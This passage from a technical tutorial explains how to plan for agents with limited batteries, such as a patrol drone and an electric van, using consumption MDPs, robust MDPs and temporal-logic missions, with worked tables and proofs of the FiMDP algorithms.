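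- a′ = −I + p(b/(1 − c) − a/c)
- b′ = p(a/c − b/(1 − c))

where a′ and b′ are the rates of change, I is the load, c is the share of the capacity in the available tank, and p sets the speed of the flow.

Suppose the drone's battery has two equal tanks (c = 1/2), p is 0.025 per minute, and the motors draw 1 unit per minute. The drone is at s with 12 units, 6 in each tank. A consumption MDP would allow an attempt, since a failed attempt and the return use only 10 units. But by these equations, the available charge runs out after just under seven minutes, with about 5 units still bound.

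Charging has a similar problem. Once the available tank is full, the charging current no longer affects how fast the bound tank fills. In this example, the remaining gap halves about every 14 minutes but never closes, so the battery never becomes completely full.

An engineer can allow for both effects by choosing a lower capacity. Under this load, a full and rested battery of 20 units delivers about 12.8 units before it cuts out, so 12 is a suitable capacity, provided the charger brings the battery to at least 19 units. The drone then arrives at s with 11 units, which is still enough for one attempt.

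Hermanns and colleagues also studied the kinetic model with random loads, using flight data from GOMX-1, a small Danish satellite. In their simplified version of the mission, the satellite switches at random between tasks that draw different currents, and its solar panels charge the battery during two thirds of each orbit. They computed the risk of running out of charge within a year for the real battery's capacity of 5,000 milliampere-hours and for a half, a quarter and an eighth of that capacity. The risk was about 3.7% for the smallest battery and 1.7 in ten billion for the next size up. These figures are upper bounds on the risk in the model, because the approximations understate the charge.

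Unlike the battery promise, this result gives a probability for a fixed period, and that probability is never exactly zero because the loads follow normal distributions. The result also depends on the quality of the battery model. Hermanns and colleagues cite tests in which the kinetic model approximated the charge of various battery types well, but *Modeling battery cells under discharge using kinetic and stochastic battery models* (2016) describes it as only a crude indication of what happens in a real battery. A safety margin based on the model should therefore be generous, even for a new battery.

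### Which errors matter

The engineer does not have to estimate the probabilities accurately, because the guarantee does not depend on their exact values. Even if the drone's attempts rarely succeed, it needs 10 units for each one, because this number depends only on where an attempt can end and how many units each move uses.

Leaving a possible outcome out of the model is much worse. Suppose the engineer overlooks a gust of wind that, once in 1,000 attempts, carries the drone to a place w, and returning from w to s takes 9 units. After one ordinary failure, the drone is at s with 11 units and tries again. If the gust hits on this attempt, the drone arrives at w with 6 units, too few to return to s. On an endless patrol, the drone will eventually be stranded this way with probability one.

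If the engineer had listed w, the strategy would have needed 5 + 9 + 2 = 16 units for an attempt. The drone arrives at s with 19 units after charging, so the patrol would still have been possible, with one attempt per charge.

The opposite mistake is to list an outcome that cannot happen. If the model lists t as an outcome but the gate to t is locked, every attempt ends at u. The drone's battery never runs out, because the strategy allows for u, but the drone never reaches its target. An engineer should therefore include doubtful outcomes when working out how much charge the drone needs, but should not rely on them to get the drone to the target.

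### Uncertain and learned models

Robust MDPs make this distinction possible. A robust MDP has a set of probability distributions for each action in each state, rather than a single one, and a strategy has to work for the worst choice from the set. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) describes a common version, the interval MDP, in which each probability has its own lower and upper limit. The set can also come from data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, gives the example of all distributions within a distance ε of the observed frequencies.

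Probability-one guarantees depend mainly on whether a probability in the set can be zero. If the drone's chance of reaching t on each attempt is between 0.3 and 0.7, the answer is the same as in an ordinary MDP. If it is between 0 and 0.7, the drone cannot count on reaching t. Giving the gust an interval from 0 to 0.01 also works as intended, because the drone then has to carry enough charge to get back from w.

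*Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms that decide whether a reachability or parity objective can be met with probability one in a robust MDP. The algorithms query a separate procedure for information about the sets of distributions, so they work for many kinds of set. The researchers tested them on models with up to thousands of states. According to *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026), this decision problem takes polynomial time for reachability and quasipolynomial time for parity objectives. The algorithms do not treat resources separately, so an engineer would first have to encode battery levels in the states.

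Data alone don't determine which outcomes belong in the model, since an unseen outcome may be impossible or merely rare. Allowing a small probability for every unseen outcome doesn't help much, since the drone could then also jump from the junction to the far end of the map. Learning methods therefore tend to assume some prior knowledge. The algorithm in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) takes the list of possible outcomes as an input and learns only their probabilities. Its implementation also assumes that each listed outcome has a probability of at least one in 100,000.

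Akshay and colleagues showed that samples alone cannot certify almost-sure reachability, but that certification becomes possible if a lower bound on all positive probabilities is known. Their method estimates the probabilities from samples and computes, for the estimated model, the average number of steps to the target from each state. These averages form a ranking supermartingale, the numerical certificate described earlier. If the errors in the estimated probabilities sum to less than 1/B, where B is the largest average, the certificate is also valid for the real system.

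For the patrol drone without a battery, always making the attempt gives a largest average of 6 steps, so the total error can be anything below 1/6. If attempts succeeded only once in 100 tries, the largest average would be 300 steps and the error would have to stay below 1/300.

B is unknown before sampling, so the method must use a worst-case bound. In the patrol example, where no state is more than three moves from t, the bound requires an error below 1/192 when the smallest probability is 1/2, and below one in 24 million when it is 1/100. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the distance to the target. In experiments, Akshay and colleagues found the condition η < 1/B overly strict. They computed certificates for seven models and then changed the probabilities slightly. The condition failed for three models, but all seven certificates remained valid.

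### Stating the mission in temporal logic

So far the mission has been a set of target states. Many real missions involve an order of visits or a forbidden area, and engineers often write them in linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula describes a run through the labels of its states, such as A for one area and B for another. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it uses operators for time:

- G A means that A holds always.
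- F A means that A holds now or at some later point.
- A U B means that A holds until B does, and that B does hold eventually.
- X A means that A holds in the next step.

GF A means that at every moment, A holds now or will hold later, so the agent visits A infinitely often. The mission "keep visiting A and B forever, and never enter C" is GF A ∧ GF B ∧ G ¬C, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

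To plan for such a mission, a computer translates the formula into a deterministic Büchi automaton. This is a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels of a run one by one. For each state and label it has exactly one next state, and it accepts the run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. If A, B and C are separate places, four states are enough for this mission:

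| Automaton state | Reads A | Reads B | Reads C | Reads none of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: waiting for A | 2 | 1 | dead | 1 |
| 2: waiting for B | 2 | 3 | dead | 2 |
| 3: round complete (accepting) | 2 | 1 | dead | 1 |
| dead | dead | dead | dead | dead |

The automaton returns to state 3 infinitely often exactly when the run visits A and B infinitely often and never enters C.

The next step is to form the product of the automaton and the consumption MDP. Each product state pairs a place with an automaton state. Costs, reload states and probabilities carry over from the map, and the targets are the pairs whose automaton state is accepting. The mission is now an ordinary Büchi objective.

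In the patrol example, suppose the drone takes pictures at t and has to deliver them at r, so A is t and B is r. It starts at s, waiting for A. From there it can reach only nine pairs, and the only target is (r, 3). In (s, 1) the drone makes an attempt if it has at least 10 units and otherwise returns to r to charge. In (s, 2) it already has the pictures, so it goes to r even with 19 units. So the drone can act differently at the same place with the same charge, depending on what it has already done.

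If v were a forbidden area C, no strategy would meet the objective with probability one, because every attempt could end at u and continue to v, from which the automaton never recovers. A strategy that meets the objective almost surely has to avoid C on every run, for the same reason it has to avoid an empty battery.

FiMDP runs the whole procedure with one line of code. Blahoudek and colleagues use the Spot library to translate the formula into an automaton. The finished strategy stores the automaton state and the resource level in memory, so it runs on the original map and the tool can discard the product. The main danger is the size of the deterministic automaton, which in the worst case is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, although many practical missions need only a few states.

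### Missions beyond deterministic Büchi automata

Deterministic Büchi automata can express the requirement that something happen again and again, but not that something eventually stay true forever. For example, they cannot express FG H, which requires the agent to eventually stay at home (labelled H) forever.

Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the runs that satisfy FG H. If it reads H repeatedly, it must eventually visit an accepting state, because a run that stays at home satisfies the formula. Now let it read one label for being away, and then H until it visits an accepting state again, which must happen for the same reason. Repeating this forever produces a run that the automaton accepts but that violates FG H because it leaves home infinitely often, which is a contradiction.

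An automaton that can guess avoids the problem. It waits in one state and may jump at any time to a second state, which is accepting but leads to a dead end as soon as the agent is away from home. It accepts a run if it can choose a time to jump after which it never reaches the dead end. This is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which makes no more guesses after reaching an accepting state. In the product, the guess becomes part of the agent's choice of action. For example, a drone that has to settle near its charger can choose the jump when it arrives at r and then move only between r and s.

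An automaton's guesses can lower the probability of success in the product. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an automaton that accepts every sequence of the letters a and b but has to guess each letter before reading it. If a fair coin produces the letters, the probability of n correct guesses in a row is 1/2ⁿ. Even the best strategy in the product therefore succeeds with probability zero, although every sequence meets the requirement.

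Hahn and colleagues call an automaton good for MDPs if, for every finite MDP, the best probability of success in the product equals the best probability of meeting the original requirement. Deterministic automata have this property, and so do limit-deterministic ones from the usual constructions. Since the definition covers every finite MDP, it also covers an unfolded MDP with a battery. Blahoudek and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that such automata would extend their algorithm to every requirement that a Büchi automaton with guesses can express, which includes all of LTL. FiMDP supports only the missions that deterministic Büchi automata can express.

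### Arriving and surviving

For a mission with a single visit, the 2021 definition of reachability requires the whole infinite run to be safe, so the agent must reach the target with enough charge to avoid running out afterwards. This makes no difference in the patrol example, because the target has a charger.

Suppose t has no charger and a headwind raises the energy needed to leave it from 1 to 13 units. The drone now needs 13 + 2 = 15 units to get from t back to r, so it would have to start the attempt with 20. After charging at r, it arrives at s with only 19, so no strategy can guarantee that it reaches t and survives. If the mission ended on arrival at t, 10 units at s would still be enough.

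Blahoudek and colleagues reduce the reachability problem to the Büchi problem by adding a state called a sink. Every move from a target leads to the sink and uses as much charge as the agent would need to survive from that target. The sink is a reload state that the agent never leaves, and it becomes the only target of the new model. An agent with enough charge to move to the sink has enough to survive in the original model, where it switches to a strategy that only keeps the battery from running out.

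To model a mission that ends on arrival, an engineer sets the energy use of the move to the sink to zero. This suits a one-way delivery or a vehicle that someone will collect. The drone may then arrive with an empty battery, so the energy use of the last move before the sink has to include landing.

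## Computing how much resource each state needs

Before planning how the drone reaches its target, we have to compute how much charge it needs in each state just to avoid running out. This amount is the state's minimal level for safety, the smallest resource level from which some strategy keeps every run safe. If even a full battery is not enough, the minimal level is infinite.

Blahoudek and colleagues split the problem into two demands on the agent:

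- On its present charge, it must be certain to reach a usable reload state.
- From each usable reload state, it must be certain to reach a usable reload state again on one full charge. This may be the same one.

A patrol drone with a capacity of only 2 units shows why reaching a charger once is not enough. Starting at s with 2 units, it can return to the charger at r, arriving with 0. After it recharges to 2 and flies back to s, it has only 1 unit left, which is too little to return again.

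### The value of an action

Suppose we know how much charge the agent needs in every state where an action can end. The value of the action is then its cost plus the largest of these amounts:

value(s, a) = cost(s, a) + max need(s′)

The maximum runs over all states s′ that action a can lead to. A reload state counts as 0 here, because the agent may arrive there with an empty battery.

If the drone needs 5 units at u, an attempt from s has the value 5 + max(0, 5) = 10, while returning to r has the value 2 + 0 = 2. The formula uses the maximum because safety must hold on every run. Averaging over the outcomes would give 7.5 for the attempt, which is too low because a drone that tried with 8 units and ended up at u would get back to s with nothing left.

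The amount of resource a state needs doesn't depend on the probabilities, so it can be computed even when they are unknown. Yin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Constrained Robotic Planning in the face of Mixed Uncertainty*, consider a warehouse vehicle that sometimes falls short of its destination and that a worker may redirect. In one example, the vehicle leaves warehouse 2 with 5 units and uses 2. It may end up at warehouse 7, which has a charger, or at warehouse 5 or 6. The move is safe only if the remaining 3 units are enough at both 5 and 6, however likely each outcome is.

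### The calculation round by round

At the start nobody knows the needs, so the algorithm approaches them from above:

1. Set the need of every state to infinity.
2. In each round, compute the value of every action from the previous round's numbers, counting reload states as 0 wherever an action can end there. The new need of a state is the lowest value among its actions.
3. Stop when a round changes nothing.

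After k rounds, the number for a state is the least charge that guarantees the agent reaches a charger within k moves. The numbers start at infinity because no charge is enough when the agent is allowed no moves. Each round allows one more move, so the numbers never rise.

A reload state also gets a number of its own, the charge that the agent needs to get from there to the next charger. For the patrol drone, the rounds look like this:

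| Round | r | s | t | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | ∞ | 2 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | ∞ | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

In round 1, only s gets a finite number, because the drone can return to r in one move. An attempt could also reach a charger in one move, but it might end at u, where the number is still infinite. The states r, t and v get their numbers from s in round 2, and u gets its number from v in round 3. In round 4, the attempt has the value 10, which does not improve on 2, so no number changes and the calculation stops.

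The drone needs 3 units to get from r or t to the next charger, and a full battery holds 20, so both chargers are usable. The drone can arrive at either charger empty, so the minimum levels for safety are 0 at r and t, 2 at s, 4 at v and 5 at u.

A capacity of 3 would be enough for safety alone, but patrolling the target takes a larger battery. To stay safe, the drone would repeatedly leave r with 3 units, reach s with 2 and return to r with 0. The levels at u and v would be infinite because the drone could not hold the 5 units it needs at u or the 4 it needs at v, but it never has to go to either place.

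### Why a few rounds are enough

The numbers reach their final values after at most as many rounds as there are states, whatever the capacity. Suppose the number for some state still falls in round k. Then the best plan from that state has a run that needs all k moves to reach a charger. If this run visited the same state twice, needing, say, 7 units on the first visit and 4 on the second, the agent could have done on the first visit what it did after the second, needing only 4 units and fewer moves. The k moves therefore start from k different states, so k cannot exceed the number of states. In the patrol example, the longest route is u, v, s, r, which takes three moves, and the numbers reach their final values in round 3.

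The method generalises a standard way of finding shortest paths. Blahoudek and colleagues noted in 2020 that it also solves a known problem about games in which one player wants to reach a goal using little of the resource while an opponent picks the outcomes.

Their proof of the bound uses the condition that every loop of moves consumes some of the resource, so the agent needs strictly less on its second visit to a state. The bound would hold without this condition, because a loop that consumes nothing doesn't bring the agent any closer to a charger. But the algorithm needs the condition to decide which chargers are usable.

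### Chargers that lead nowhere

The rounds above assume that every charger is usable. The algorithm then treats each charger whose own number exceeds the capacity as an ordinary place. It repeats the whole calculation with the remaining chargers, because losing one can make others unusable.

For example, an electric van with a capacity of 10 units might drive a one-way circuit with chargers at A, B and C. It uses 6 units from A to B, 8 from B to C, and 12 from C back to A.

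| Pass | Chargers that count | A | B | C | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 6 | 8 | 12 | C |
| 2 | A, B | 6 | 20 | 12 | B |
| 3 | A | 26 | 20 | 12 | A |
| 4 | none | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | |

The algorithm deletes C because the van can't get from there to any other charger. The first pass keeps B because the van can get from there to C, but C is the only charger it can reach, so B has to be deleted too. A then has no charger within reach. A driver who checked only the distance to the next charger would leave A, recharge at B and C, and then run out of power.

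If the van can also drive around the block at A for 5 units, A needs only 5 units in every pass and stays usable. The van can stay safe forever by circling the block, but it must never leave for B, even though the charger at B works. Blahoudek and colleagues illustrate the same effect with four reload states. Only one is unusable at first, but deleting it makes two more unusable, which leaves one.

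A deleted charger cannot become usable again, because deleting other chargers can only raise the amount of resource needed from it. That amount therefore stays above the capacity, and so does the value of any action that might lead to the deleted charger.

### Why the result is correct

The final levels are high enough because, from any state with a finite level, an agent with that much charge can reach one of the remaining chargers. From there, it can always reach another on a full battery.

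They are also no higher than necessary, provided that every deleted charger really is a trap, where no strategy can rule out exhaustion. Suppose this is true of the chargers deleted so far, and the algorithm now deletes B. Consider any strategy that starts at B:

- If it can lead to a charger that the algorithm deleted earlier, the agent may run out after that.
- Otherwise, some run uses more than a full battery before it reaches a remaining charger, or never reaches one. If there were no such run, the number for B would have been within the capacity. A run that never reaches a charger also empties the battery, because every loop of moves uses some of the resource.

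Either way the agent may run out, so B is a trap too.

This argument fails if a loop consumes no resource. If the patrol drone could hover at s without using energy, 0 units would be enough there, but the algorithm would still give s a level of 2. The algorithm could even delete a usable charger if the only way out of it leads to a landing pad where the drone switches off for good. The drone is safe on the pad, but it never reaches another charger, so the algorithm treats the first one as unusable. Both errors make the algorithm too cautious, and an engineer can correct the second by marking the pad as a reload state, like the sink in the reachability construction.

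### Running time

Each pass takes at most as many rounds as there are states, plus one to confirm that nothing changes. The number of passes is at most one more than the number of chargers. FiMDP's source code documentation gives a worst case of |R| · |S|² steps, where |R| is the number of reload states and |S| is the number of states.

For the Manhattan model, one pass computes at most about 63 million action values (the number of states times the number of actions), and each is a simple sum. The actual count should be much smaller, because a pass ends as soon as the numbers stop changing.

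The calculation uses the capacity only as a limit for comparison, so once the capacity exceeds the need of every state, raising it further has no effect. This probably helps explain why the computing time in the Manhattan test levelled off above a capacity of 95.

FiMDP also offers a solver that keeps the numbers from the first pass after each deletion and lets them rise, instead of resetting them to infinity. In the van example, once C is infinite, B becomes infinite in the next round and A in the one after that. This can be faster, but the worst case depends on the largest amount an action consumes. Suppose an agent needs 1 unit to reach a charger that turns out to be unusable and 1,000 units to reach a good one, and waiting in place uses 1 unit per step. Its number starts at 1. After the deletion, waiting once and then using 1 unit seems to be enough, so the number rises to 2. It keeps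 rising by 1 each round until it reaches 1,000 after 999 rounds. Starting again from infinity gives 1,000 in a single round.

Finding the safe states is simpler when there is no resource to track. A state is unsafe if every action there can lead to an unsafe state. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, show that working backwards from the known unsafe states takes linear time. TarjanSafe, a forward search that did well on earlier benchmarks, can take exponential time. An engineer could apply the backward method to the unfolded MDP, but its running time would then grow with the capacity.

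### Safe actions

An action is safe if its value, computed from the minimal levels, is at most the current resource level. In a usable reload state, the value only has to be at most the capacity, because the agent leaves with a full battery. At s, returning is therefore safe with 2 or more units, and an attempt is safe with 10 or more, the threshold the drone used in the earlier examples.

An agent that starts with at least the minimal level and takes only safe actions never runs out. The proof shows that its level always stays at or above the minimal level of the state it is in:

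- This is true at the start.
- Suppose it is true in a state s, where the agent has ℓ units. At least one action is safe, because the minimal level of s is the lowest value among its actions.
- If the agent takes a safe action of cost c, then c plus the largest need among the possible next states is at most ℓ. The remaining ℓ − c units therefore cover the need of whichever state comes next. In a reload state, the same argument works with the capacity in place of ℓ.

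Since no minimal level is negative, the resource level never falls below zero.

The agent can stay safe without knowing its resource level. In each state, the action with the lowest value is safe at the minimal level and hence at every higher level, so a memoryless strategy that always takes this action is enough. For the patrol drone, this strategy is to always return from s to r. To reach the target, the drone has to take other safe actions when its battery allows.

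In the 2020 paper, Blahoudek and colleagues defined safe actions more narrowly, calling an action safe only if it was safe at the state's minimal level. By that definition, an attempt from s would not be safe even with a full battery, because the attempt's value of 10 is above the minimal level of 2. The 2021 definition takes the current level into account.

By convention, every action counts as safe in a state with an infinite minimal level, so that the strategy is defined everywhere. Software that checks actions while the agent is running must therefore first check that the level is finite.

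### What an infinite level tells the designer

An infinite level means that no strategy can rule out exhaustion from that state, even with a full battery, although the agent may still survive by luck. The state is not necessarily a problem for the mission, because every action that can lead there also has an infinite value, and a safe strategy avoids those actions. The designer has to act if the agent starts in such a state or the mission requires visiting one.

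A state's level may be infinite because the battery is too small or because of the map. To find out which, the designer can repeat the calculation with unlimited capacity, which FiMDP accepts. If the level is still infinite, no finite battery would help. For example, the agent may be in a dead end, or it may have to hover in front of an occupied charger with no limit on the wait.

If every charger has a finite number in this calculation, the largest of these numbers is the smallest capacity at which every charger is usable. That capacity is 3 for the patrol drone and 12 for the van on the circuit. The numbers from later passes cannot be used this way. For example, with a capacity of 10, the van's third pass gives 26 for A, although a capacity of 12 would make all three chargers usable.

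Yin and colleagues recommend checking feasibility before deployment. If no feasible strategy exists, they suggest looking for causes such as too few charging stations or poorly located ones, and then adding or moving stations. On the van's circuit, a fourth charger halfway between C and A would be enough, because the longest stretch would then be the 8 units from B to C, within the capacity of 10.

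Their own check searches forward from the start and keeps every place the vehicle can reach without running out of the resource on the way, including dead ends. If the target is not among these places, no strategy can reach it, but even if it is, the vehicle may still end up stranded.

Yin and colleagues also use this search to remove places and actions before they unfold the model, which consistently shortened the computation in their experiments. The reduced model can still contain paths that exceed the capacity, although they state that it cannot. In the patrol example, the search keeps the attempt at s because a drone that comes straight from r has used only 1 unit. But after two failed attempts, the drone has used 17 units since it last charged, and a third would bring the total to 22, exceeding the capacity. The unfolded model tracks the exact level and blocks this attempt, so the error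 does not affect the final strategy. However, the reduced model alone is not enough to determine which actions are safe.

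## Computing a strategy that succeeds with probability one

A drone that takes only safe actions never runs out of charge, but it may fly back and forth between r and s forever, so the strategy must also get it to the target. Blahoudek and colleagues compute such a strategy in three stages. They first work out how much charge the agent needs to have some chance of reaching a target while surviving every unlucky outcome. They then make sure it can keep trying, which gives the Büchi guarantee. Finally, they make a small change to the model to cover missions that require only one visit.

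### Hoping for one outcome and surviving the others

For safety, the value of an action is the amount of resource it uses plus the largest amount needed after any of its possible outcomes. This formula fails for reaching the target. Let x be the charge that the patrol drone would need at s to be certain of reaching t. A failed attempt uses 5 units, returning to s uses 3 more, and then the drone needs x again. So x would have to equal 8 + x, which is impossible for any finite x.

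The formula would be right against an opponent. Against chance, it is enough for one outcome to lead towards the target, as long as the agent survives all the others. The algorithm therefore gives each possible outcome s′ of an action a hope value:

hope(s, a, s′) = max(need(s′), largest safe(s″) among the other outcomes s″)

Here need(s′) is the charge with which the agent can safely try for the target from s′, and safe(s″) is the minimal level for safety. The hope value is the charge the agent must have left after the action so that it can go on towards the target from s′ and survive anywhere else. The safe value of the action adds the cost and uses the cheapest outcome to hope for:

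safe value(s, a) = cost(s, a) + min hope(s, a, s′)

Suppose an action costs 3 units and can end at x or y. At x the agent needs 4 units to survive and 9 to try for the target. At y it needs 6 to survive and 7 to try. If the agent hopes for x, it needs max(9, 6) = 9 units after the action. If it hopes for y, it needs max(7, 4) = 7. The smaller requirement gives the safe value, 3 + 7 = 10. An agent that starts with 10 units and ends up at x has 7 left, which is too little to try for the target but enough to survive.

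### The calculation for the patrol drone

The algorithm again works in rounds:

1. Compute the minimal levels for safety.
2. Set the need of every target to its safety level and the need of every other state to infinity.
3. In each round, compute the safe values from the previous round's needs. The new need of a state is the lowest safe value among its actions. Targets keep their safety levels.
4. Replace every need above the capacity with infinity. In reload states, replace every need within the capacity with 0, because the agent may arrive there empty.
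5. Stop when a round changes nothing.

After k rounds, the need of a state is the smallest level from which some safe strategy has a positive chance of reaching a target within k moves. For the patrol drone, the safety levels are 0 at r and t, 2 at s, 4 at v and 5 at u, and the rounds look like this:

| Round | r | s | t | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | ∞ | 10 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
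| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | ∞ | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 13 | 12 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

In round 1, only the attempt from s has a finite safe value. If the drone aims for t, it needs 0 units at t and 5 at u in case the attempt fails, so the attempt needs 5 + 5 = 10. In round 2, the drone needs 1 + 10 = 11 units to leave r and make an attempt. A full battery holds 20, so r counts as a good charger and the need at r becomes 0.

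This makes the return from s to r useful in round 3. The return uses 2 units, and the drone can reach r empty, so the need at s falls to 2. A drone with 2 units at s cannot try the direct route now, but it can recharge and try later. The lower need at s then reduces the needs at v and u.

### A bound on the number of rounds

Blahoudek and colleagues proved that the needs reach their final values after at most K rounds, where

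K = |R| + (|R| + 1)(|S| − |R| + 1)

and |S| and |R| are the numbers of states and reload states. For the patrol example, K is 2 + 3 × 4 = 14, although five rounds are enough. The capacity does not appear in the formula.

The proof looks at the shortest lucky route to a target and cuts out anything unnecessary:

- If the route passes the same charger twice, the agent leaves with a full battery both times. It could have done on the first visit what it did after the second.
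- If the route passes some other place twice without a recharge in between, the agent can skip that loop too. It then has at least as much charge as before, so it stays safe.

The shortest route therefore contains each charger at most once. The chargers divide it into at most |R| + 1 stretches, and no place occurs twice within a stretch. Since a stretch contains at most |S| − |R| places, K is slightly larger than necessary.

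A route sometimes has to revisit a place after a recharge. A drone at u with 5 units can reach t only by flying through v and s to r, and then back through s to t. This route has five moves, so the need at u reaches its final value in round 5.

### From needs to actions

Because the needs alone do not determine the drone's actions, the algorithm also keeps a list for each state, in which each entry pairs a level with an action. The first entry pairs the state's safety level with a safe action. Whenever a round lowers the state's need, the algorithm adds an entry with the new need and the action that achieved it, replacing any earlier entry at the same level.

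For s, the list ends up with two entries:

| From level | Action at s | Round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | attempt | 1 |
| 2 | return | 3 |

The drone uses the entry with the highest level that does not exceed its charge. It therefore makes an attempt if it has 10 to 20 units and returns to r if it has 2 to 9. It never arrives at s with less than 2 units if it started with enough charge to be safe.

Suppose the drone starts at s with a full battery and fails twice:

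| Place | Charge on arrival | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| s | 20 | attempt, fails |
| u | 15 | continue |
| v | 14 | continue |
| s | 12 | attempt, fails |
| u | 7 | continue |
| v | 6 | continue |
| s | 4 | return |
| r | 2 | recharge and leave |
| s | 19 | attempt, succeeds |
| t | 14 | recharge and leave |
| s | 19 | attempt |

After recharging, the drone has enough for two more attempts, because a failure takes it from 19 units at s to 11.

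The algorithm must keep the older entries in the list. If it kept only the last action it found for s, the drone would always return to r and never try the direct route. Returning has the lowest need, but it helps only because the drone takes a different action after recharging.

A similar problem could arise at the chargers. Suppose a second charger q is next to r, and flying between them uses 1 unit. In round 2, r gets need 0 and the entry "go to the junction". In round 3, q gets need 0 and the entry "go to r". From round 4 on, flying from r to q has a safe value of 1, which is less than the 3 for going to the junction. If the algorithm changed r's entry to the action with the lower value, the drone would fly back and forth between the two chargers forever. The algorithm keeps the old entry because the need at r is already 0 and cannot fall further.

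These details ensure that an entry from round k can lead to a target within k moves. If a move has the intended outcome, the agent's resource level is at least the need that the algorithm computed for the new state in round k − 1. Needs never rise from one round to the next, so the entry the agent uses there comes from round k − 1 or earlier. After at most k such moves in a row, the agent reaches a target.

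### Deleting chargers from which the target is out of reach

A strategy from the first stage has some chance of success, but if it fails once, it may not get another try. Suppose the drone has a third option at s, a shortcut that uses 3 units and leads either to t or to a charger w in a closed yard, each with probability 1/2. From w the drone can only circle back to w, which uses 1 unit.

The safe value of the shortcut is 3 + max(0, 0) = 3, since the drone can survive at w by using the working charger there. The first stage would therefore send the drone down the shortcut whenever it had at least 3 units. Half the time, the drone would end up in the yard, where it could recharge forever but never reach the target again.

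The second stage removes such traps. If a charger still has an infinite need at the end of the first stage, the algorithm stops counting it as a charger and repeats the whole calculation, including the safety levels. In the example, w no longer counts as a charger, so circling there empties the battery, and both w and the shortcut get infinite values. The drone has only its two old options at s, and the second pass gives the same final needs as before.

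To survive an unlucky outcome, the agent must now reach a charger from which it can try again, as well as keep its battery from running out.

One deletion can make another necessary. Consider a vehicle with a capacity of 10 units that has to keep visiting a target M. It can wait at a charger A, using 1 unit per step, or drive from A to M, using 4 units. From M it can only drive on to a charger B, using another 3. It can wait at B, again using 1 unit per step, but no road leads back.

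| Pass | Chargers that count | Need at A | Need at M | Need at B | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 0 | 3 | ∞ | B |
| 2 | A | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | A |
| 3 | none | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | |

In the first pass, the algorithm keeps A because the vehicle can drive from there to M and survive afterwards. It removes B because the vehicle can't reach M from there. Without B, a vehicle at M has no charger left to go to, so the safety level of M becomes infinite and A has no usable target either. The algorithm correctly finds that no strategy visits M again and again, even though the vehicle can easily reach it once.

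As in the safety calculation, there are at most |R| + 1 passes. The patrol drone example takes only one pass because both chargers have a finite need from the start.

At the end, the needs equal the safety levels computed with only the remaining chargers, because an agent with that much charge can get to a remaining charger. From any of these, it can safely try for the target on a full battery. In the patrol example, the final needs of 0, 2, 0, 5 and 4 are exactly the levels required for safety. The drone therefore needs no extra charge at the start to reach its target, provided it chooses sensibly when to try.

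### Why repeated attempts succeed with probability one

The strategy keeps the agent safe because every entry in its lists allows for all possible outcomes. The rest of the proof by Blahoudek and colleagues applies the coin argument to visits to the chargers:

1. The agent visits the remaining chargers infinitely often, because every loop of moves uses some of the resource and a safe agent has to refill.
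2. Each time it leaves a given charger, it has a full battery and uses the same lists. Its chance of reaching a target from there is therefore the same every time. There are only finitely many chargers, so all of these chances are at least some fixed δ > 0.
3. The chance that m separate tries all fail is at most (1 − δ)ᵐ, so the agent reaches a target with probability one.
4. At the target it still has at least the safety level, so it can get to a remaining charger and start again. For every number n, it makes at least n visits with probability one. All these statements hold together with probability one, so the agent visits targets infinitely often.

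The bound on the rounds gives a value for δ. A lucky route has at most K moves, and each move has probability at least p, the smallest transition probability, so δ can be pᴷ. For the patrol drone this is 1/2¹⁴, or one in 16,384. The drone's actual chance is much higher, because it makes up to two attempts on each charge and so succeeds before the next recharge with probability 3/4. Ten attempts in a row fail with probability 1/1,024, which is below 0.001.

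If each attempt had only a 1% chance of success, the drone would use the same lists but need 688 attempts to bring the chance of failure below 0.001.

It remains to show that the algorithm doesn't reject a mission that some cleverer strategy could achieve. Call a strategy winning if it is safe and visits targets infinitely often with probability one. A winning strategy can never lead to a deleted charger:

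- Suppose this is true of all chargers deleted so far, and the algorithm now deletes another charger d.
- If a winning strategy could lead to d, what it does from there would also have to be winning. It would therefore avoid the chargers deleted earlier.
- So it would stay safe using only the chargers that still counted before the deletion, and it would have a positive chance of reaching a target from d. But the algorithm deleted d precisely because no strategy can do this.

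Every winning strategy therefore uses only the remaining chargers. To be safe, it must start with at least the safety level for those chargers, which is the level the algorithm reports.

### Missions that need only one visit

The vehicle that cannot return from B would fail a patrol but could still make a single delivery to M. The second stage is too strict for single-delivery missions because it deletes chargers that the agent needs only after the delivery.

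The sink construction described earlier removes this obstacle, because the move from a target to the sink consumes as much of the resource as the agent needs to survive from that target. For M, this is 3 units, which is enough to reach B. The algorithm for the Büchi objective then runs on the model with the sink as its only target.

| Pass | Chargers that count | A | M | B | Sink | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
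| 1 | A, B, sink | 0 | 3 | ∞ | 0 | B |
| 2 | A, sink | 0 | 3 | ∞ | 0 | |

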